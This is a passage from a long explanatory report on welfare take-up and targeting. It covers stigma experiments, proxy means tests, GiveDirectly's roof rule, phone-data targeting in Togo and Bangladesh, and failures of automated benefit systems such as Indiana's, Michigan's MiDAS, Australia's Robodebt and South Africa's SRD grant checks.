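They also ran two online experiments with 1,258 people to check how the wording worked. The wording reduced the shame people expected to feel about receiving the help, but did not change their opinion of the programme. This makes it more likely that the letters worked by easing shame rather than by making rental assistance look more generous or easier to get.

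### Claiming in front of other people

Friedrichsen and colleagues ran an experiment that ruled out ignorance and paperwork as reasons for not claiming. They brought 441 people, nearly all of them students, into a laboratory in Berlin in 2015 and 2016 and put them in groups of three. Everyone took a quiz of 18 general-knowledge questions. The person ranked first in each group would earn €16, the second €11 and the third €6, which the third could raise to €9 by claiming a transfer.

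Before they learned their ranks, participants had to say whether they would claim if they came third. They answered once for a private version, where they only had to click on a screen, and once for a public version, where they had to walk across the room and collect a slip of paper from the experimenter's desk. The researchers also varied between sessions whether the ranking followed the quiz scores or a random draw, and whether the money came from the other two players or from the experimenter.

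| Ranking | Who paid | Participants | Would claim in private | Would claim in public | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Other players | 165 | 87.9% | 57.6% | 30.3 |
| Random | Other players | 159 | 86.2% | 67.3% | 18.9 |
| Quiz | Experimenter | 69 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 17.4 |
| Random | Experimenter | 48 | 91.7% | 89.6% | 2.1 |

In the first row, a person who walked to the desk showed everyone that they had done badly in the quiz and were willing to take other players' money. Nearly a third of the participants gave up a 50% pay rise to avoid this. In the second and third rows, a claimant revealed only one of these things, and the gap was smaller. In the last row, a claimant revealed neither, and the gap could not be distinguished from zero. The walk was the same in all four rows, so the nuisance of getting up cannot explain the result. With only 48 people in the last test, a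 true gap of perhaps 11 points could have gone undetected, but that is still far short of 30.

In the second row, people whose low rank was pure bad luck still held back from claiming in public, because claiming meant living off the others. A benefit without a means test may therefore carry some stigma if other people think they are paying for it, even when claiming it reveals nothing about a person's abilities.

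Near the end, each player voted on whether the transfer in their group should be private or public. The public version put claimants off, so it would have saved money for the players in the top two places, but more than half of them voted for privacy. Of those who did, 82% agreed that they did not want the claimant to feel ashamed. So the players who were paying seem to have disliked stigma even when it would have saved them money.

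The 30 points can't be assumed to hold for a real benefit. Only €3 was at stake, whereas a real claimant might be facing eviction, and a larger gain would lead more people to claim despite their embarrassment. On the other hand, the audience was a room of strangers, whereas the Charity Organisation Society's agents took an applicant's story to people the applicant knew, such as the landlord and neighbours.

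### Hiding a benefit from an interviewer

Celhay and colleagues looked instead at people who had already claimed. They linked two American surveys to New York State's payment records for 2007 to 2012. In the larger survey, 25% of the 79,707 households on SNAP and 59% of households on cash welfare did not report the benefit. Very few people reported a benefit that they did not get.

Forgetting could explain some of this, so the researchers looked for a pattern that forgetting would not produce. If claiming is shameful, it should be less so where many neighbours also claim. In neighbourhoods where the share of households on SNAP was ten percentage points higher, recipients were 0.9 points less likely to hide that they claimed. For cash welfare the figure was 3.2 points. The researchers controlled for income and many other characteristics, and got a similar result for SNAP when they used only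 the differences in participation that came from how far people lived from a welfare office. People in high-claiming areas were no more willing than others to answer a question about their earnings, so they were not generally more cooperative.

The pattern for SNAP appeared only when an interviewer asked the questions, by telephone or in person. Neighbours made no difference among households that posted the form back. For cash welfare, the effect on postal replies was smaller and not statistically significant, but it was not close to zero. The survey office sent interviewers to households that had not returned the form, so the method was not assigned at random. Those households were slightly poorer and more urban, and the researchers adjusted for such differences.

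This is good evidence that stigma exists and depends on who is watching, but weaker evidence that it is large. Misreporting would differ by only about 4.5 percentage points between a neighbourhood where half the households were on SNAP and one where almost nobody was, against an average of 25%. Celhay and colleagues call the effect small compared with other causes of misreporting, such as poor recall. People should also hide a benefit more readily than they give one up, because not claiming loses them money for food and lying to an interviewer does not. However, the study may understate stigma because it could include only people who had claimed, and the most ashamed presumably had not.

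### Which benefits carry the most shame

Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, suggest that earlier results conflict partly because researchers meant different things by stigma. In four surveys of 11,164 Americans in total, they distinguished four kinds: thinking poorly of people who receive a benefit, feeling ashamed at the thought of receiving it, expecting to be looked down on for receiving it, and expecting to be treated badly when applying.

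Shame about oneself was most closely associated with not wanting to apply. Among people on low incomes, a respondent whose shame was one standard deviation higher (the typical distance of an answer from the average) was 18.8 percentage points less likely to say they would apply. This is a correlation between two survey answers, and nobody in the survey was applying for anything. For some people, a general dislike of government benefits may explain both answers.

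Stigma depended heavily on the programme. It was highest for rental assistance and cash welfare and lowest for Medicaid, which provides health insurance. Respondents expected less judgment and better treatment with the Earned Income Tax Credit than with rental assistance. This fits the letter experiments, in which wording about shame helped with rental assistance but not with tax credits.

The researchers then described invented programmes to 4,000 people, varying ten features at random, and asked which of each pair carried more stigma. Programmes limited to families of three on $10,000 a year or less were about four to five percentage points more likely to attract stigma than ones open to families on up to $58,000, so a strict need test itself adds stigma. Respondents also thought they would feel slightly more ashamed of unrestricted cash than of help in kind. Friedrichsen and colleagues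 had recommended cash because neighbours cannot see it in a shopping basket. Both could be right if food vouchers expose the claimant more but seem more respectable to receive.

Conservatives were 3.7 points less likely to say they would be ashamed of a programme with heavy paperwork and other requirements than of one with light requirements, while liberals were 3.2 points more likely. Some people therefore appear to see a demanding test as proof that the recipient deserves the money. Stigma may also help keep such tests in place, since people with a low opinion of recipients were much more willing to accept burdensome rules. This is one step in the cycle of conditions and suspicion that van Oorschot and Roosma described.

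These findings come from rich countries, but they bear on cash transfers in poorer ones, where governments and donors have often had to choose between paying everybody as a right and selecting the eligible. *Targeting and Universalism* calls these the two core principles of social policy. A grant for only the poorest tenth of a village identifies them to their neighbours, which a grant for everyone does not, and if the New York pattern holds elsewhere, shame should be greatest where recipients are so few. Families just above the line may also resent recipients if they are nearly as poor and can see who was paid. Local evidence is needed to judge how strong either effect is in a particular village, since receiving help may mean something quite different where almost everybody is poor.

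### How much stigma explains

Lack of information and the effort of applying have better-documented effects than stigma. Information alone added five percentage points to SNAP enrolment among elderly people, and help with the application added another seven. Wording meant to reduce shame raised completed applications for rental assistance by about 11% but had no measurable effect on take-up of the tax credit. Stigma is probably a secondary reason why entitled people do not claim most benefits, and a larger one where the benefit is visible or unpopular. Manchester and Mumford's ratio of four to one suggests a larger role for stigma, but it depends on a model, so the experiments deserve more weight.

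The letter experiments may still understate the effect of stigma. A few kinder words are unlikely to remove most of a person's shame, and the most ashamed may not open the envelope. Stigma can also cause some of the ignorance. Celhay and colleagues point out that when people hide a benefit, their friends don't learn from them that they could claim it too. In the SNAP experiment, 82% of the people who got both the information and the offer of help still did not enrol. Some were presumably not eligible or stood to gain very little, but shame could account for some of the rest. The evidence does not support a single percentage for the share of non-claiming that stigma causes, so an agency that wants one would have to measure it for the benefit it runs.

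### Whether a machine lessens the shame

If shame depends on who is watching, people might claim more readily when software handles the application instead of a caseworker. The New York surveys offer the nearest support, since neighbours' behaviour affected what people told an interviewer about SNAP but not what they wrote on a postal form. But the postal form did not decide whether anyone received benefits. Neither the letter experiments nor the Berlin experiment compared human decisions with a machine's, so they cannot show that automated judgment reduces shame. Whether claimants think an AI decision is fair is also a separate question from whether they would be less embarrassed to apply.

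Automating the decision would probably have a modest effect at most. It would most directly affect the fear of being treated badly when applying. In the survey by Lasky-Fink and colleagues, that fear accounted for about 29% of the variation in willingness to apply that their model could explain. In a separate model, shame about oneself accounted for about 67%. A person who thinks less of herself for needing help may still do so when software approves her claim. The Berlin participants did not want the other players to see them, and software would not have hidden them on the walk to the desk. Other people can also still learn of a claim if the agency pays in vouchers or writes to the applicant's employer to check her wages.

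## Statistical proxies for poverty in cash-transfer programmes, 1990s to now

Since the 1990s many governments in poorer countries have used a formula to decide which households are poor enough to receive cash. An ordinary means test depends on payslips and tax records, but as Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Targeting the Poor*, most people who might qualify in these countries work informally and have no record of their earnings. A proxy means test instead estimates a household's standard of living from things an interviewer can see or easily check, such as the roof, the floor and the number of people living there. The interviewer does not ask about drinking, male visitors or efforts to find work.

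### How a proxy means test works

The agency starts with a detailed survey of perhaps a few thousand households. Interviewers record what each one ate, bought and grew, and work out its consumption per person. Economists usually prefer consumption to income because a farmer's income may arrive in one month while the family eats in all twelve. The interviewers also note the household's visible traits. An analyst then runs a regression, which finds the weights that make those traits predict consumption as closely as possible:

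ln(consumption per person) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

The x's are the traits and the b's are their weights. Because the equation uses the natural logarithm, ln, each weight corresponds to a percentage difference in consumption. If a metal roof has a weight of 0.25, households with one consume about 28% more than similar households without one.

The agency multiplies the weights by 100 to turn them into points. It then sends interviewers with a short questionnaire to every household in the programme area, including the great majority that were not in the survey. A simple formula, with invented numbers, might look like this:

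| Trait | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.30 | 30 |
| Each household member | −0.10 | −10 |
| Metal roof | 0.25 | 25 |
| Cement floor | 0.30 | 30 |
| Head finished primary school | 0.15 | 15 |
| Owns a bicycle | 0.10 | 10 |

If the poverty line is $1 per person per day, the cut-off is zero points, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A woman who finished primary school and lives with her three children in a house with a metal roof, an earth floor and a bicycle would score 30 − 40 + 25 + 15 + 10 = 40 points. That corresponds to about $1.49 per person per day, so the agency would refuse her, even if her husband had bought the roof and the bicycle before he died last year and the family now lived on 70 cents each a day. A household of seven people with no schooling and a thatched roof would score −40, or about 67 cents, so the agency would pay them, even if money from a son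 in the city brought them up to $1.20.

A regression predicts the typical consumption of households with the same traits, so its predictions bunch towards the middle and make the poorest households look better off than they are. Suppose 20% of households are poor, log consumption follows a bell curve, and the traits explain half of the variation in it. Only about 12% of households would score below the poverty line. The agency would miss about 60% of the poor, and about a third of the households it paid would not be poor. If it raised the cut-off until it was paying 20% of households, it would miss a little over 40% of the poor, but the share of recipients who were not poor would rise to the same level.

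### How many poor people the formulas miss

In *A poor means test?* (2018), Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle evaluated proxy means testing with data from nine African countries. In a summary for the IMF (2017), they wrote that the formulas could at least halve the inclusion error in most cases, but only by excluding many poor households. They also simulated a budget large enough to end poverty if officials had known exactly who was poor, and none of the methods cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter. The standard formulas, which fit the average household, did especially badly at reaching the poorest. Regressions that fit the poor end of the distribution generally did better.

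Such tests may understate the formulas' errors, because they assume the survey's consumption figures are accurate. *A very poor means test?*, a study from the French development research centre CERDI, allowed for mistakes in those figures and found 10% to 34% more targeting errors when the programme used a poverty line of $1.25 a day. The mistakes mattered much less when the programme targeted the poorest 30%, because they moved households across a fixed line more than they changed how households ranked.

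Schemes that cover a whole age group miss far fewer of the people they are meant for. According to a report published by the Church of Sweden, exclusion errors were below 10% in four universal schemes, and below 2% in Georgia's old-age pension and Mongolia's payments for children. South Africa uses a simple means test to exclude people who are better off, and its errors were 8% for the old-age grant and 13% for the child grant. Jacob Kushner's *A journalist visits GiveDirectly villages in Kenya* cites a study that found an exclusion error of 46% in Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme. These rates have different denominators, because each scheme is meant for a different group. A universal pension is meant only for people over a certain age, so its exclusion error can be 2% even though it pays nothing to a destitute couple of 40.

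Programmes can also ask neighbours who is poor. Alatas and colleagues (2012) compared the two approaches in 640 Indonesian villages. In some, the government used a proxy means test based on assets, in others villagers met and ranked every household from richest to poorest, and the rest used a hybrid. The researchers then checked the lists against consumption, counting a household as poor if it lived on less than $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices.

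The proxy means test misclassified about 30% of all households, rich and poor, and the other two methods about 33%. The proxy means test missed about half of the poor households. Alatas and colleagues judged that the differences between the methods were too small to change poverty much in a typical programme.

*Targeting the Poor* also tested for elite capture, in which local leaders steer benefits to their relatives and friends, and concluded that it did not explain the villagers' extra errors. However, the payment was only about $3, so leaders had little reason to interfere. The villagers made more errors because they had a different idea of poverty. The 2010 version of the paper reports that their lists matched consumption less well than the formula's lists did, but were closer to how individual villagers ranked one another and to how households saw themselves. Villagers were also more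 satisfied with the lists and the process when the community had chosen. The 33% therefore partly measures disagreement about what poverty is. Someone who thinks the villagers know best could treat their ranking as the truth and count the formula's departures from it as errors.

### Paying some people or paying everyone

Targeting cash transfers by formula may help the poor more than equal payments to everyone, even if the formula misses half of them. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes vs. Targeted Transfers*, argue that targeted programmes may produce much larger welfare gains because the same budget gives each poor recipient a much larger payment.

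A government with $100,000 to give to 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, could pay every household $100, and the poor would get $20,000 in total. If it instead used a formula that approved 200 households, half of them poor, each recipient would get $500 and the poor would get $50,000. But 100 poor households would get nothing, including some living next door to equally poor families that got $500. Hanna and Olken count this unequal treatment as a drawback of targeting. They also note that withdrawing a benefit as people become better off works like a tax on their gains.

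Brown and colleagues, however, found in a 2016 version of their paper that equal payments to everyone, or payments based on the number and ages of household members, reduced poverty as well as the formulas did, or almost as well. The two conclusions are partly about different things, since a programme can help some poor families a great deal without moving many across the poverty line. The share of people who are poor also matters. If 600 of the 1,000 households were poor, equal payments would send them $60,000, and even a perfect formula could add only $40,000.

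### Thatched roofs in Kenya

GiveDirectly, an American charity that typically gives a poor household about $1,000 by mobile phone, began by enrolling Kenyan families who lived in homes of mud and thatch, which was close to a proxy means test with one variable. In *Targeting innovation in Kenya* (2015), GiveDirectly explained that housing material was a strong proxy for poverty in the area, was easy to check and hard to fake, and had been suggested by villagers in focus groups. Staff could also check roofs using satellite images. According to *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact* (2021), the charity used a thatched roof as its only household criterion in a randomised trial covering 653 villages between 2014 and 2017.

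Households eligible for GiveDirectly's transfers in an early trial were poor, consuming an average of 65 cents per person per day, and 74% were below the Kenyan poverty line. But *GiveDirectly* (2017), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which recommended the charity to donors at the time, questioned whether recipients were much poorer than their neighbours. GiveDirectly's charts showed a clear gap between mud-and-thatch homes and cement ones, but a fairly small one between mud-and-thatch homes and mud homes with iron roofs. When GiveDirectly asked villagers to nominate poor households, they named some with iron roofs.

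The payments also changed the trait the charity used to find recipients. Recipients told GiveWell that a thatched roof leaked and needed replacing every three or four months, at a cost of about $12 plus labour. In one village, more than three-quarters of recipients bought an iron roof. These families may still have been poor, but a later programme using the same test would have excluded them.

Kushner found several ways the roof test went wrong when he visited Siaya County in 2014. His cases do not show how common such errors were, because he interviewed 15 people and GiveDirectly had sent him to a place where it knew there had been trouble. GiveDirectly's staff said an elder in the village of Koga had told families with tin roofs to squat in empty thatched houses. One recipient said the families had promised him some of the money. The elder admitted misrepresenting households but said he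 had been working for the whole community, and he lost the position he had held for 35 years.

Another man in Koga did live under thatch, but he was grazing cattle when the enrolment team arrived. He said his sister-in-law, with whom he was on bad terms, told the team he had moved away. His appeal failed, so he got nothing even though he met the criterion, much like an American claimant who misses an interview.

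In 2013, GiveDirectly had started testing the alternative of paying almost everyone. It randomly assigned 19 villages to a "saturation" rule, which excluded only households with fully permanent homes, and 18 to the thatch rule. About 90% of households qualified under saturation and about 50% under the thatch rule. The charity hoped that saturation would reduce tension, cost and cheating. GiveDirectly's *What happened when we gave to whole villages* reports no clear gain. Only about half of the indicators of tension were lower in saturation villages, and enrolment costs were less than 5% lower. False claims of eligibility were 3.6% under saturation and 4.3% under the thatch rule.

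Focus groups also had to choose between paying the poorest people in two villages and paying everyone in one. Every group chose the poorest in both villages. But Kushner reports that when asked about their own village, residents preferred paying everyone. GiveDirectly kept the thatch rule.

GiveDirectly had to drop its thatched-roof rule in 2015, when it moved to Homa Bay County, where grass was scarce and fewer than 3% of homes had thatched roofs, compared with about 40% in Siaya. In *How do we tell who is poor*, the charity describes testing other housing materials, points systems, staff ratings and nominations by villagers. The nominations were cheap and seemed fair to villagers, who nevertheless sometimes named members of their own clan ahead of poorer people. The Indonesian finding about elite capture therefore may not hold where clans are strong. No single trait could replace the roof,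 so the charity adopted a formula that combined housing, assets and signs of vulnerability such as homelessness, widowhood or a child heading the household.

In a sample of 423 people, GiveDirectly's formula picked recipients who consumed an average of 50 cents a day, against 86 cents for the community as a whole, though GiveWell did not consider these figures very reliable. The formula was harder to cheat than the roof test, partly because GiveDirectly kept its details secret. That secrecy also made it harder for staff to explain to a family why it had been left out.

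The main problem in Homa Bay was that many households refused to take part, which a better formula could not help with. In 2015–16 about 45% of households there declined, whether or not they were eligible, amid rumours that linked GiveDirectly to the devil. In GiveDirectly's programmes elsewhere, about 5% or fewer usually declined.

By 2019 GiveDirectly was enrolling every household in each village where it worked in Kenya, and in nearly all its villages in Uganda. Its 2013 trial had given it little reason to stop selecting households, but GiveWell's *GiveDirectly* (2019) provides a better one. Average consumption was 79 cents per person per day in villages of the kind where GiveDirectly now paid every household, and an estimated 78 cents among the households it had selected under the old method. GiveWell had expected whole villages to be somewhat better off. It thought that the old test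 might not have been very good at finding the poorest households, or that the charity had moved to poorer areas. In either case, choosing among neighbours seemed to gain little, while it took staff time and risked conflict.

Rwanda's government does not allow this approach. To qualify there, a household had to belong to one of the two lowest official poverty classes and score 45 or less on a ten-question index. In late 2017, 57% of the households on GiveDirectly's lists met both conditions.

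GiveDirectly still pays whole villages by default, according to its *How do you decide to whom to give cash transfers*. It now tests villages instead of households, using poverty data from national surveys. A destitute family in a better-off village therefore gets nothing, and no interviewer visits to assess its need. Carolina Toth, a GiveDirectly manager, reported that people in the saturation villages had mentioned tension mainly with neighbouring villages that received nothing.

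### Phone records in Togo and elsewhere

In 2020 the Togolese government wanted to send money quickly to people who had lost work in the pandemic, but it had no register of the poor, and visiting every household would have taken months. Its emergency programme, Novissi, paid people through their mobile phones, and when it expanded into rural areas, researchers used phone records to decide whom to pay. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes the programme as an example of rapid targeting where ordinary data are missing or out of date.

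Phone-based targeting works like a proxy means test but predicts poverty from phone use instead of housing features such as roofs and floors. Researchers survey a sample of people to learn how poor they are. With each person's consent, they match the answers to records of when, where and how often that person calls, texts or buys airtime. They train a machine-learning model to predict poverty from these records, then apply it to everyone else's. The government pays people whose predicted consumption is below a cut-off.

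*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) compared the errors of Togo's Novissi programme with those of other methods the government might have used. Novissi's exclusion errors, meaning poor people left without aid, were 4% to 21% lower than if the government had paid people in the poorest areas. They were 9% to 35% higher than with a complete register of households, which Togo did not have and had no time to build. These are relative changes, so if paying by area missed 50% of the poor, a 21% reduction would still leave about 40% without help. Using phone data and machine learning was therefore a modest improvement on the other methods available to the government.

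Later studies found that the method's accuracy depends heavily on where people use it. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) ran the same analysis in four countries. It measured accuracy by the correlation between a household's predicted wealth and its actual wealth, based on the assets it owned, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The last column of this table is a rough calculation from those correlations, assuming a bell curve and a programme that pays the 30% of people with the lowest predicted wealth. Choosing the same number of people at random would miss 70% of the poorest.

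| Country | People surveyed | Area | Correlation | Share of poorest 30% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | 4,345 | Whole country | 0.59 | about 43% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 | Whole country | 0.44 | about 51% |
| Malawi | 5,469 | Five largest cities | 0.42 | about 52% |
| Afghanistan | 528 | Rural part of one province | 0.20 | about 62% |

Part of the difference comes from the areas covered, because a national model can do well by telling urban people from rural people. Among rural people alone, in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.37. By the same rough calculation, a programme choosing among rural people would miss about 55% of the poorest 30%. An agency faces this harder task when it has already picked out the poor districts.

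The models also predict lasting poverty better than sudden hardship. Their predictions had correlations of at most 0.17 with food security and close to zero with income. A woman whose husband died last year would also be hard to identify by this method.

*Poverty Mapping* also describes an earlier Afghan study in which researchers tested whether phone records could identify households eligible for a programme for the ultra-poor. Combining phone records with survey answers worked best. Given one eligible and one ineligible household chosen at random, the combined model would rank them in the right order 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

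None of these correlations covers people without phones. Aiken and Blumenstock's team note that this may not add exclusions in a programme like Novissi, which can pay only phone owners anyway. It could in a scheme for the rural poor in general. In Togo, leaving out a penniless man without a phone therefore counts as an exclusion error if one measures against everybody who needed the money, but not if one measures against phone owners.

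In the largest comparison, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tested phone data in Bangladesh against a proxy means test and villagers' own rankings. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but phone data were more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen. Accounting for the method's costs and errors, the researchers estimated that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

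According to *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, the Bangladeshi programme gave $300 each to 22,000 of 106,000 households, or $6.6 million in total. If a home visit cost $5, visiting all 106,000 would cost $530,000, or 8% of that sum. If the payments had been $30 each, the visits would cost 80% as much as the payments, and a cheaper method that made more errors could leave the poor better off.

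### Where judgments of worth come back

The main argument for these methods, apart from cost, is that they leave out conduct. An interviewer for a proxy means test visits people's homes, as agents of the Charity Organisation Society did, but she records the floor material, not her opinion of the housework. Sylvester Smith, whom Alabama cut off from aid because of a weekend visitor, would have scored the same without the visitor. Cruder rules can also be much worse at reaching poor people. In slides for a talk on the Bangladeshi work, Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues cite a 2004 review in which one in four anti-poverty programmes was regressive, meaning that poor people got less than their proportionate share.

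Proxy formulas still involve judgments of worth, starting with the definition of poverty. The Indonesian formula treats two households as equally poor if each person lives on $1.80 a day, even if one is an elderly widow and her granddaughter and the other includes two healthy grown sons. Villagers might well put the widow first because the sons could earn more. In CARIN terms this is a judgment about control, and many people would think it reasonable. But defining poverty by consumption is also a judgment that what people could earn should not count. Officials also assume that members of a household share what it has. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) warn that household data may be a poor guide to how individual members live, so a neglected wife in a comfortable home does not appear as poor.

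Designers also choose which traits a formula counts. GiveDirectly added widows and child-headed households to its Homa Bay formula partly because residents were likely to see that as fair. Widowhood may predict poverty, but a formula can give it more weight than the survey data justify because people feel that widows deserve help. If the designers do not publish the formula, outsiders cannot tell how much of that weight comes from the data.

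People sometimes treat a proxy for poverty as evidence of conduct. In 2017 GiveWell wondered whether families with iron roofs had been luckier than those with thatched roofs or had managed their money better. If they had managed better, GiveDirectly might be systematically choosing people less likely to use cash well by selecting families with thatched roofs. GiveDirectly replied that, among eligible families, the poorer ones improved their nutrition more and the better-off ones invested more. A Victorian committee might have used GiveWell's concern as a reason to refuse aid to families with thatched roofs, but GiveWell was still recommending GiveDirectly in 2019. Conversely, a household that had gone without for years to buy an iron roof could complain that the test penalised it for saving.

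Phone data make such judgments harder to detect. The four-country study used around 2,000 measures of phone use, most of which recorded behaviour, such as calling at certain hours or travelling between towns. The model uses these measures only to estimate need. But while any villager could see who had a thatched roof, a refused applicant could not learn which of her habits had counted against her.

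A hearing of the kind that *Goldberg v. Kelly* required would help mainly where an interviewer had made a mistake, such as recording an earth floor as cement. The widow with the metal roof has no such mistake to point to, because the interviewer recorded everything correctly and none of the questions was about her husband's death.

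## Automated refusals and fraud scores in benefit agencies, 2006 to 2026

From the mid-2000s, agencies that had estimated poverty by formula began to automate other checks, such as whether a claimant had sent in the right papers, had reported her income correctly or was likely to cheat. Most of the early systems were simple. The harm they did depended largely on how officials had set them to treat missing or doubtful records, and on whether the claimant or the agency had to prove what had happened.

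### Missing documents in Indiana

In 2006 Indiana turned to IBM to modernise how it decided who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid and cash welfare. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *IBM awarded post-judgment interest to 2017 in long-running dispute*, the new system, known as "modernization", was meant to move away from the face-to-face contact with caseworkers that claimants were used to.

The ACLU, a civil liberties group whose Indiana branch fought the refusals in court, reported that the state could ask an applicant for as many as 20 to 30 documents, including bank statements, identity cards and utility bills. If even one was missing, the state refused the application. The refusal letter, which sometimes went to the wrong address, told applicants that they had "failed to cooperate" but not which document was missing.

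Suppose the state asks for 25 documents and each has a 98% chance of reaching the right file. If those chances are independent, all 25 arrive for only about 60% of applicants. The other 40% look uncooperative, whether the post, the scanner or the applicant lost the missing documents.

These were procedural denials like Boston's in the 1970s, except that a claimant in Boston could argue with her caseworker. Applicants in Indiana had to guess what was wrong and often had no particular person to ask.

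In *Perdue v. Gargano* (Justia, 2012), the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the notices explained too little and so violated due process, but that the state could go on refusing food stamps to people who failed to cooperate. The ruling helped applicants who could find a missing bill, but not those who had no bill to send, for instance because they were staying with a friend who paid the utilities.

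By then the state had already dropped the system, ending the contract in 2009 and setting up a "hybrid" that kept the call centre but brought back face-to-face contact. The state and IBM sued each other over the ten-year, $1.3 billion contract, and the state's highest court eventually found IBM in material breach, as Justia's *State v. Int'l Bus. Machines Corp* records. Insurance Journal's *Indiana Court* (2019) reports that IBM finally owed the state $128 million in damages, less nearly $50 million in fees that the state owed IBM. The case was between the state and IBM, so the applicants who had lost benefits had no share in the award.

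### Fraud findings in Michigan

Indiana used its system to refuse people who had not proved their case, while Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of a crime. The state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS to work more efficiently, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' and sent claimants questions online when the two differed. Many people never saw the questions, and the system could treat a failure to answer as grounds for finding fraud.

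A mismatch between two records can show that the agency overpaid a claimant, but not that she meant to deceive anybody. An employer may have put a week's wages in the wrong quarter, or she may have misread the form. Michigan's MiDAS system nonetheless made findings of fraud, which concern conduct, from data about amounts. The agency then imposed steep fines. It also seized wages and tax refunds to recover the money, without due process, as the State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged when it settled a lawsuit over the system.

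The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported about 50,000 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, affecting about 40,000 residents. In August 2015 it began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case.

Estimates of the error rate in Michigan's unemployment fraud cases vary. The University of Michigan gives 93%. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) describes a review of more than 62,000 cases, of which the agency reversed about 44,000. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives 85% for what seems to be the same review, but WKAR's counts come to about 70%. The 93% probably refers to a different set of cases.

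Even the 70% is remarkable, because the review that WKAR describes looked at people who had been fined and had not appealed. Most of the people in Michigan who let the accusation stand were innocent, so the lack of an appeal did not show that someone had no case. They may have missed the notice, misunderstood it or thought they could not win.

The agency refunded $20.8 million. A class action then took nearly nine years and went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice, according to Bridge Michigan. It ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for just over 3,000 people, or less than $7,000 each on average. They were about one in thirteen of the 40,000 residents the agency had counted.

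### Averaged income in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover past overpayments from welfare recipients, going back to the financial year 2010–11. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the Department of Human Services had tax office data on annual earnings. It divided each person's annual figure evenly across the year, a method that APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an official overview of the later public inquiry, calls income averaging.

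A woman might spend the first half of a year on benefit with no earnings, then stop claiming when she finds a job that pays A$1,000 a fortnight. By the end of the year she has earned A$13,000. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 for each, including the 13 when she was out of work. She truthfully reported earning nothing in those fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each.

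The size of her false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$500 a fortnight would cut the benefit by A$200, so over 13 fortnights she would appear to owe A$2,600.

A second example is a woman who did cheat. She earned A$1,000 a fortnight while drawing the full benefit, then stopped both working and claiming.

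| | Earnings per fortnight on benefit | Earnings per fortnight off benefit | Averaged earnings | Debt by averaging | True overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimant | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$2,600 | A$0 |
| Cheat | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$500 | A$2,600 | A$5,850 |

Averaging produces the same bill for a person with steady income and a person with irregular income if their annual totals are the same. The bill is accurate only for the person with steady income, and many people claim benefits because their income was not steady.

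A crude estimate like this could still have been a reasonable way to choose which files to check. Before Robodebt, compliance officers had used tax data roughly in that way. They contacted the recipient, examined the file and used their legal powers to ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report reposted by Self-Employed Australia, the department treated the tax data as its main source on earnings and could act on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. If recipients did not supply details that contradicted the figure, the department would automatically raise a debt, possibly with a 10% penalty added. The honest claimant in the example would have had to find payslips from a job she might have left five years earlier, to prove that she had not been working before she started it.

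Officials had reason to doubt the method before the scheme began. LSJ, a law journal, reports that the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Commissioner found no evidence that it passed this on to the Department of Human Services at the time. But in January 2015 Human Services told its own minister in a brief that the law might need to change, and Social Services pressed the same concern over the following weeks. The scheme went ahead without a change in the law.

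Australia's Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for another three years. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful the same year. According to The New Daily (2023), the government had by then wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, roughly A$2,000 each, and the settlement reached in 2020 was worth A$1.2 billion. The government also reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

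### Bank deposits in South Africa

South Africa automated the decision about who was in need. In May 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which paid R350 a month to unemployed adults aged 18 to 59 who had no other support. New regulations in April 2022 made applications online-only and opened the grant to anyone with "insufficient means". The income threshold was R350 a month at first and later R624.

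The social security agency, SASSA, ran two automated checks. It looked for the applicant's name in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also asked banks how much money had come into her account that month. If the deposits exceeded the threshold, SASSA refused her. If the bank and the databases disagreed, SASSA relied on the bank check.

The checks could not distinguish income from other deposits, or current database entries from outdated ones. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on someone else's behalf. A woman whose sister sent her R700 for a relative's funeral would have been over the limit for the month. The High Court of South Africa's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another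 v Minister of Social Development* (2025) records that people remained on the databases long after leaving a job or a course, and that the government expected applicants to get the entries corrected. The judge, Leonard Twala, called that expectation absurd.

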